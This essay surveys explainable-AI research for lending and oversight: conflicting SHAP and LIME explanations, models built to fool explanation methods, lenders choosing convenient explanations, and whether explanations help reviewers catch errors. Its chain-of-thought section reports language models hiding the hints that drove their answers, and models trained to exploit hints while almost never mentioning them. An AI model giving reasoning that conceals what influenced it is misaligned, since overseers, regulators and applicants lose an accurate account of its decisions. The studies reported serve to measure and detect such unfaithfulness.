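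The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk ratings, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German credit data, which have 20 inputs, than on the defendant data, which have seven. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the most important words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered.

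In a survey, Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. In the two-input example, SHAP gives income +1/8, while a method that only changes the applicant's income and reruns the model would give it 0. Both figures are correct. The disagreement becomes a problem when a lender has to use one of them to state the "principal reason" for a refusal, because the choice of method may determine which reason the applicant reads.

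*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could give applicants more consistent reasons, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Explanations that hide a biased rule

A dishonest provider can also design a model to produce misleading explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes models, built using data on reoffending, crime and credit, that decided about real people purely by race or gender. For most of the cases tested, LIME and SHAP named a harmless input as the most important one. Both methods learn about a model by trying it on artificial cases, so a provider can make the model behave differently on those cases, much as Volkswagen made its cars behave differently during emissions tests.

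LIME was easier to fool than SHAP, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence for both. An auditor could also have caught these models without any explanation method by comparing their decisions across race or gender, because the models still discriminated against real people.

### The provider's freedom to choose

Lenders can also influence explanations without cheating. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that the provider chooses the explanation method, its settings, the people it compares an applicant with, and the model itself. Each choice can change the explanation, and there is often no objective reason to prefer one option.

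On the German credit data, researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. A lender could use whichever one suited it best in its letter to the applicant, and the letter would still be true.

The choice of model can change the explanation even when it barely changes the decisions. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. In another test, the researchers trained a model to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of model on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two models were hard to tell apart.

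Bordt and colleagues accept that these explanation methods are useful when everyone wants the same thing, such as when developers look for faults in their own model. But a bank and an applicant it refused a loan have opposing interests, so the bank has a reason to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a regulator who can run the system should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly.

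Regulators would do well to check explanations by running the system, but a loan applicant cannot do that. The stated reason may be her only clue about which entry on her file to check, even if the lender chose that reason from a hundred others.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that there is no single true reason for a complicated model's decision. This is a serious objection to ranking the inputs by importance, because the ranking depends on choices that the model does not determine. It matters less for counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check by rerunning the application with the changed inputs.

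Rudin concludes from faults like these that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested them against a provider with opposing interests.

### What an honest explanation lets someone conclude

Even a true explanation may reveal very little. Suppose two lenders refuse a woman who earns $28,000, and both truthfully tell her that $30,000 would have been enough. She finds a job that pays $35,000 and applies again.

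| Income | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| $28,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| $30,000 | Approves | Approves |
| $32,000 | Approves | Approves |
| $35,000 | Approves | Refuses |

Lender A approves everyone who earns at least $30,000. Lender B's model approves people who earn between $30,000 and $32,000 and refuses everyone else. A complicated model can contain a strange rule like this without anyone noticing. The two lenders' letters are identical, so an applicant cannot tell which model she is dealing with. If she also knew that more income never hurts an applicant, she could rule out Lender B's model.

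Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this problem into a mathematical theory. They start with all the models that a person thinks the lender might be using. Learning the decision in her own case rules out some of these, leaving a set P. The explanation may rule out more, leaving a smaller set E. They then draw a random sample of other cases and list every combination of outputs that the models in each set could give for them. The explanation is *informative* if, for a large enough sample,

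Pr(E allows fewer combinations than P) > 0.

This test is easy to pass, because an explanation needs to restrict the model's behaviour in just a tiny region around the applicant. A letter that only repeated the decision would fail, although it would be perfectly faithful.

The common methods also fail if the model can be arbitrarily complex. The proofs use the fact that a flexible enough model can fit the explanation of one case and still give any outputs for the other people in the sample. The table gives the main results. A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly, which is close to what LIME estimates. The *depth* of a decision tree is the largest number of tests it applies to any one person.

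| Explanation | Uninformative for | Limits that make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth models in general, even if the score cannot change fast | Neither the score nor its rate of change can change fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | A known maximum depth |
| Anchors (short rules) | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | A known maximum depth, or a rule with no exceptions |
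| Counterfactual, any change that works | Trees of any depth and continuous models | A known maximum depth, or a limit on how fast the score can change if the lender also reports the new score |
| Counterfactual, smallest change that works | None of the kinds of model above | None needed |

A small decision tree shows why a limit helps. A tree with at most three yes/no questions per applicant sorts everyone into at most eight groups and gives each group one score. The refused woman is in one group, and the approved applicant in her counterfactual must be in another, which leaves at most six groups for any other scores. A tree of unlimited depth can always add more groups, so the counterfactual restricts only the decision it describes.

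The last row of the table also applies to the two lenders. If each could guarantee that an income of $30,000 was the smallest sufficient change, the woman would know that $29,000 was not enough. She still could not tell Lender A from Lender B, because the guarantee does not cover incomes above $30,000.

Günther and colleagues show that if a type of explanation is uninformative for one person, collecting such explanations from any finite number of people is uninformative too. SHAP can be uninformative even for additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. It accurately measures how far an applicant's age moved her score from the average, but if the curve for age can jump anywhere, she learns nothing about the score of someone a year older.

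These theorems set a demanding standard in that they concern what someone can rule out with certainty. A sensible applicant would still think Lender B's rule unlikely. Günther and colleagues leave probable conclusions to future work, and they still consider explanations useful for exploring data and finding faults in code. Their results cover only data in tables. But the results apply even if the lender is honest and its software makes no errors, so catching dishonest lenders would not solve the problem.

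### When language models give their own reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this text looks much more like a human explanation than a list of SHAP values does. To test whether the text is faithful to what the model did, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful account should mention the hint.

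Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hints tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign of honesty. When Chen's team rewarded models during training for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

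Young repeated the test with more explicit hints on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, with and without hints, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate varied considerably by type of hint.

| Hint | Share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
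| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

A lender might worry about explanations that omit what influenced a decision. If a loan officer adds a note that he expects a refusal, a model might follow his opinion but justify the refusal entirely from the applicant's file.

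In Young's study, newer models acknowledged the hints more often than older ones. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the older DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor, QwQ-32B. A second method of scoring the same answers also showed both improvements, although it gave quite different percentages. A model's size had little to do with its score.

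DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's, probably in part because Young's hints were easier to notice and he counted acknowledgements more generously. The 25% and 90% figures therefore do not show that models have improved that much since the Anthropic study.

Earlier research supports a more modest claim of progress. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered models' written reasoning, for example by adding mistakes, to see whether the answers changed. Larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to work through problems at length. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that these models describe the hints that influence them much more reliably than other models do.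 *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that their reasoning was still not entirely faithful, even on ordinary questions with no planted hints.

The answers people normally see reveal less about what influenced a model than its reasoning does. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may just leave it out. Either way, an applicant who receives only a letter written by the model may never learn about an influence that the lender could find in the model's recorded reasoning.

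### Whether a model's reasons predict its behaviour

Defenders of stated reasoning reply that a planted hint is an easy shortcut, which a model can follow without writing anything down. They argue that a model is more likely to write out its reasoning when a problem takes several steps to solve. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this with hints that models had to decode, for example by multiplying large numbers. The 11 models tended to write out their reasoning even when they could have decoded the hint silently, as long as nobody told them to conceal it.

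That is encouraging for complicated tasks such as checking a long set of accounts, but less reassuring about prejudice, because a model can react to a foreign name without any calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that written reasoning can be "performative", meaning that a model keeps writing out reasoning long after it has reached an answer.

A different defence starts from what explanations are for. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, patients or employees, and asked each for a yes/no judgment and an explanation. Other AI models then predicted how the same model would judge a real case that differed in at most two details. They made one prediction without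 seeing the explanation and one after seeing it. The researchers calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The explanations reduced errors in the predictions by 11% to 37%. For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 79% would remove nine of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, a reduction of 30%. A model's own explanations helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have access to some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

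In the same experiment, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

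Explanations from the largest models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, misled the predictors in this way about 6% to 8% of the time, roughly half the rate for the smallest models. But among the companies' closed models, size made no clear difference to the gain. In a test on predicting income, changes to education made misleading explanations more common, but changes to race or sex did not. The researchers think most of the failures there reflect difficulty in describing a complicated judgment, not an attempt to hide bias.

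These results do not contradict Günther and colleagues, who ask what an explanation guarantees about any model that might have produced it. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help on average with actual models and similar cases. That average may be useful to a bank that wants to understand its system, but an applicant with one letter cannot use it to tell whether her letter is misleading.

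Rudin pointed out that an explanation can predict a model's answers well and still misdescribe how the model works. If two inputs tend to occur together, someone would have to change one without changing the other to find out which one affected the answer.

### Explanations with tested guarantees

The disagreement would be easier to settle if lenders had to supply evidence with their explanations. Günther and colleagues recommend adding information about the model, such as its complexity or how quickly its output can change. For the woman who earns $28,000, the most useful addition would be a guarantee that more income never lowers a score. A lender can build a model with that property and prove it to a regulator. She would then know from the same letter that $35,000 is enough if nothing else changes.

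Lenders could choose their explanation method, its settings and the comparison group before they receive any applications, and publish a cryptographic commitment to those choices. This would prevent them from searching through many explanations for the most convenient one. They could still choose a convenient method at the start, so a regulator would need to examine that choice.

A regulator could test the lender's refusal letters. Suppose it takes 1,000 refusals in which the lender named a missed payment as decisive, removes the missed payment from each file and reruns the model. If 980 become approvals, the stated reason was correct in 98% of cases. The regulator could then restore the missed payments and change only the postcodes. If 300 refusals become approvals, the letters were mostly true but left out an important factor, the applicant's postcode.

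If the lender uses a language model, the regulator could run the planted-clue test on the real system. It could add an officer's opinion to some files, find the decisions that changed and count how many of the letters mentioned the opinion. It should check the letters as well as the model's reasoning, because Young found a large gap between reasoning and final answers. Developers have not had a standard test for this. Anthropic acknowledged in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by Mayne and colleagues, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

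## Whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs

An explanation can faithfully describe what a system did without helping anyone notice that the result is wrong. The loan officers, doctors and caseworkers who see an output before it takes effect are usually best placed to notice. In dozens of experiments, most of the explanations researchers tested did not help people catch wrong outputs, although rules on human oversight often assume that explanations do.

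### How experiments test this

In a typical experiment, people decide some cases alone, some with an AI's answer, and some with the answer plus an explanation. Researchers then test whether the explanation improves appropriate reliance, meaning that people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

Suppose loan officers review 100 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, and 80 are right. The table gives invented results for three groups of officers.

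| What the officers see | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68 | 12 | 76 |
| Recommendation and a persuasive explanation | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| Recommendation and an explanation that exposes mistakes | 72 | 6 | 86 |

Officers who see the persuasive explanation make more right decisions, although they catch only two of the system's 20 mistakes instead of eight. The lender would get even more decisions right by accepting every recommendation, since 80 of the 100 are right. Officers do better than the system only when the explanation exposes the system's mistakes. Researchers call it *complementary performance* when people and an AI together do better than either does alone.

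Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that many earlier studies could not distinguish real help from persuasion, because the AI was much more accurate than the participants. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would probably have raised their scores.

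Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or, for the logic questions, gave a short argument for an answer.

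On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when the AI highlighted words to explain its answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but explanations never improved the result significantly. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. This didn't happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

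### Readable models and missed mistakes

If explanations of opaque models do not help, people might do better with a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used two features for some participants and eight for others, but the two versions nearly always gave the same predictions.

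People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula priced it too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

Too much information may have distracted the participants who could see the model's formula. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms almost eliminated the difference between those who could see the formula and those who could not.

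This does not refute Rudin's case for readable models. The researchers who noticed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data were examining rules before any hospital used them, while these participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another. A lender might benefit more from having experts study a readable scorecard once than from showing it to loan officers with every file.

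### Clinicians and biased diagnoses

Professionals can miss mistakes too, even when an explanation shows the cause. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose hospital patients from descriptions. The clinicians saw an AI's predictions, and a randomly chosen group also saw explanations that marked the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

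Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used an ordinary model with explanations. With a biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop, according to a summary of the study, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that exposed the bias by highlighting low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The highlighting shows which part of the image the model used, but a doctor still has to work out that the model is using age as a shortcut.

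Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with highlighting as well. The increase from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

### The average across 106 experiments

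Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared performance using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference in average scores by the typical spread of scores. If the typical spread is ten points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
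|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually made people more accurate, but on average people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

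Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate both at identifying birds and at detecting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own 73%.

The result for explanations is an average over many different kinds, so it could conceal a few that work. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that explanations may help when people also learn the correct answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 papers gave any participants this feedback. With explanations and feedback, *g* was +0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included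 zero. With explanations but no feedback, *g* was −0.31, and the interval excluded zero.

Feedback may teach people which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the experiments compared people who got feedback with people who did not, so something else about those studies could have caused the difference. Loan officers would have trouble getting such feedback, because they learn whether a borrower repays only months or years later, if at all.

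### Language models that explain themselves and cite sources

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of language models, which can generate a fluent justification for any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a language model's answer, which was right half the time, with or without an explanation and links to sources.

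| What people saw | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed so often with wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against the model's answer when the sources contradicted it.

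Some explanations did reveal the mistake by contradicting the answer. In one, the model answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People were less likely to accept wrong answers with such contradictions than wrong answers with no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people can't rely on a model's mistakes being so visible.

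Later experiments mostly had similar results. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. Written reasoning made people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. Even the tutors made the wrong decision about three quarters of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion with written reasoning. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, but did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy.

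*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's answers after they saw a prediction and again after they saw its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were right both times. In these cases, the explanation did no extra harm but also did not help people recover from the wrong prediction.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether arguments on both sides would work better. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The second column of figures below is derived from the accuracy measures they report.

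| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is persuasive but not informative. Their figures are more favorable to the reasoning than that, because people who saw all of it accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments on both sides. The people who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, which matters more when a mistake is serious. But each group had only 25 people, so a difference of six points could be due to chance. When Bansal and colleagues highlighted evidence for the two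 most likely answers, people's overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Whether people use the evidence

Sources look more promising than written explanations, and people seem to want them. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the two documents behind each verdict one click away. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the AI was right or wrong, and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. In early trial sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to make them consider its verdict.

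A source is useful only if it exists and supports the claim. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 5% to 18% of the web links AI systems cited did not work, and that the systems had invented 3% to 13% of the links they cited. The system that gave the most links per question also had the highest rate of invented ones. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, compared with 19.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's. Software can catch dead links, but someone still has to check whether a working link supports the claim, and a long list of sources makes that more work.

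### When an answer is cheaper to check than to work out

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps people check the answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time than finding the path.

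Quoted passages can work in the same way. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia settles the question. But highlighting can fail when the task is to classify a film review. An AI might label a review positive and highlight "Right from the start the special effects wowed me", although the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlighted sentence is in the review, but readers cannot tell from it what the rest says.

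Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people check the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, they found no clear case where the explanation itself produced such a gain. They made these judgments after the results were public, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis than as proof, though it fits the later studies of sources.

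An unfaithful explanation can still be useful in this way. An AI might find a path by one method and draw it by another, and the path would be just as easy to check. Fok and Weld think ease of checking matters more than faithfulness for a person making a single decision. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender uses postcodes still needs a faithful explanation, because the regulator is checking the process.

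In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain from being right, rather than inevitably accepting its wrong answers. In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path it highlighted passed through a wall.

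Highlighting the path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers on small and medium mazes, but they accepted fewer on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, so an explanation may have to save a lot of effort before people change their behaviour. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to read and when they earned more for being right. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", took more effort to check than a line on the maze.

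Fok and Weld count these results as support for their account. The experiments also show that people need a reason to make the effort of checking, as well as a way to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) includes both in its criteria for judging how a model should display its reasoning.

For a lender, this favours explanations that point to evidence. Suppose a language model reads 60 pages of bank statements and reports a missed payment. If it quotes the entry and gives the page number, a loan officer can check it in seconds. If the bank reversed the charge a week later, the entry won't show that, so the officer may have to read the next page too. No quotation can show whether the applicant would repay a new loan.

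### Human oversight as a safeguard

These findings cast doubt on rules that depend on a person to catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. A vendor can blame the official who made the final decision, and the official can blame the system's recommendation. Before an agency adopts a system, Green wants it to show evidence that oversight works and to get approval after public review.

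Experiments suggest that overseers who can interpret a system's outputs and know about automation bias, as intended under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, may still miss a wrong output. If the system is more accurate than its reviewers, their corrections may add mistakes. An agency might still want a reviewer to hear a person's objections or consider facts missing from the file, which most experiments do not test.

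Defenders of oversight can reply that task design matters. In the apartment experiments, people did better when they made their own estimate first or when a note flagged an unusual case. The studies of sources also offer some support for Colorado's rule that a reviewer must look at the primary evidence.

Some ways of making people think harder have drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which measures such as making people wait for the AI's explanation led them to accept fewer of its wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones. People did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. The wording of a prompt can matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People prompted about the plan's assumptions missed significantly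 fewer errors than those given a "what if" prompt.

The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that training may help people catch wrong outputs if it includes real mistakes and the correct answers. A presentation warning staff about automation bias gives them no practice at recognising when their own system is wrong.

### Testing oversight in real workplaces

Most of the evidence comes from short experiments, often with online workers who had little at stake. In several, the AI was wrong in half the cases. A loan officer might instead work for years, with a backlog of files, using an AI that is wrong in one case out of 50. Officers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, but their experience may also help them notice things an online worker would miss.

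A lender could test whether explanations help its loan officers catch wrong outputs by planting mistakes. Suppose it gives the officers 2,000 files over six months, and in 100 of them the system recommends a refusal because of a missed payment by someone else with the same name. Half the officers see only the recommendation, and the other half also see an explanation with a link to the payment record. The lender compares how many planted mistakes each group catches, how many sound recommendations each group rejects, and how long each group takes. It stops every planted refusal before a letter goes to the applicant.

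A lender that plants mistakes to test its reviewers should choose them carefully. Fok and Weld object to judging people only by how a decision turns out, because two borrowers can submit identical loan applications and only one may default. An officer who approved both could not have known which one would. A false entry is a fairer test, because anyone who checked the name and date of birth on the file would find it. The lender should also plant some biased recommendations, since a reviewer who is good at finding clerical errors may still miss a pattern that shows up only across many files.

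Hospitals could run similar tests using old scans whose diagnoses were confirmed by later examinations. If reviewers with explanations caught no more of the planted mistakes than reviewers without them, the organisation would need a different explanation or check. If neither group caught many, the organisation could not honestly tell a regulator that human review protects people from the system's mistakes.

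## Whether an explanation gives grounds to overturn a decision

If a loan officer misses a mistake, the refused applicant may be the only person who could still catch it. The lender will want a reason to change its decision, and a suspicion is not enough. Researchers have recently tried to work out what counts as a good enough reason and whether the usual explanations provide one.

### Recourse and contestation

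Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a woman who earns $28,000 and explains that she needed to earn $30,000. The explanation helps her with *recourse*, which means accepting the decision and finding out what to change to get a better one. She can look for a better-paid job and apply again. It does not help her with *contestation*, which means claiming that the decision was wrong. Even if she is sure she could repay the loan on $28,000, nothing in the explanation supports her. It would help her contest the decision only if she already earned $30,000, because she would then know that the lender had the wrong figure.

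Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that useful advice concerns things people can change, such as their income, whereas evidence of discrimination tends to concern things they cannot easily change, such as their age or race. Software that searches for useful advice will therefore tend to skip the facts people would need for a complaint.

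### How a refusal can be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the lender's own aims. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know in advance who will, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and approves those above a cut-off, say 80%. An applicant who thinks the lender was wrong could try to show any of the following.

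| Claim | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal was wrong about the facts | She would have repaid | She would have made every payment |
| The refusal was wrong given the evidence | Correct data and a correct estimate would put her above the cut-off | 85% of people with her income and record repay, but the model estimated 70% |
| The model is wrong somewhere nearby | It misjudges someone similar to her | It is wrong about people who earn $29,000 but may be right about her |

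A lender can follow the evidence correctly and still refuse an applicant who would have repaid. If 70% of similar applicants repay and the lender's cut-off is higher than that, the lender refuses them all, although most would have repaid. Lenders accept such mistakes when they set a cut-off. The weakest ground for complaint is that the model made a mistake about a similar applicant. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, so Freiesleben and colleagues do not think such a mistake justifies changing the decision about the person complaining.

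### Why common explanations show only nearby mistakes

An explanation can look like strong evidence when it conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which estimates how each input affects the output near one case, also indicated that asking for more money would improve the applicant's chances. The argument does not depend on this tree, which no sensible lender would use. It classified about 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%.

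Two loan applications that differ by 38 marks should surely get the same decision, so a model that approves one and refuses the other must be wrong about one of them. The mistake may be the approval, since the refusal was correct if the applicant was a bad risk at both amounts.

The researchers prove that this problem is general, even if the common-sense rule is right. The table shows an invented model adapted from their proofs, with a cut-off of 50%.

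| True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 26% | 52% | Approve | Refuse |
| 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

A counterfactual explanation might correctly tell an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying that someone only slightly more likely to repay would get a loan. But the model is right to reject the applicant, and its mistake is to approve the other person. Between 55% and 60%, the model's estimate falls as the true chance of repayment rises. LIME could reveal this error, but the model still makes the right decision for applicants at both 55% and 60%.

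Anchors looks for a short rule that nearly always determines the outcome in similar cases, such as "any missed payment in the past year leads to a refusal". An applicant might object that people with large savings should get a loan despite a missed payment. If she is right, the rule leads to wrong refusals only for people with large savings. If she is one of them, her own refusal was wrong, but she could have argued that without knowing the rule.

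Günther and colleagues showed that an explanation may reveal little about a model's other decisions. These proofs also show that even a mistake in another decision need not affect the decision about her.

### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision: disagreement between equally good models, incorrect data, and facts the model left out.

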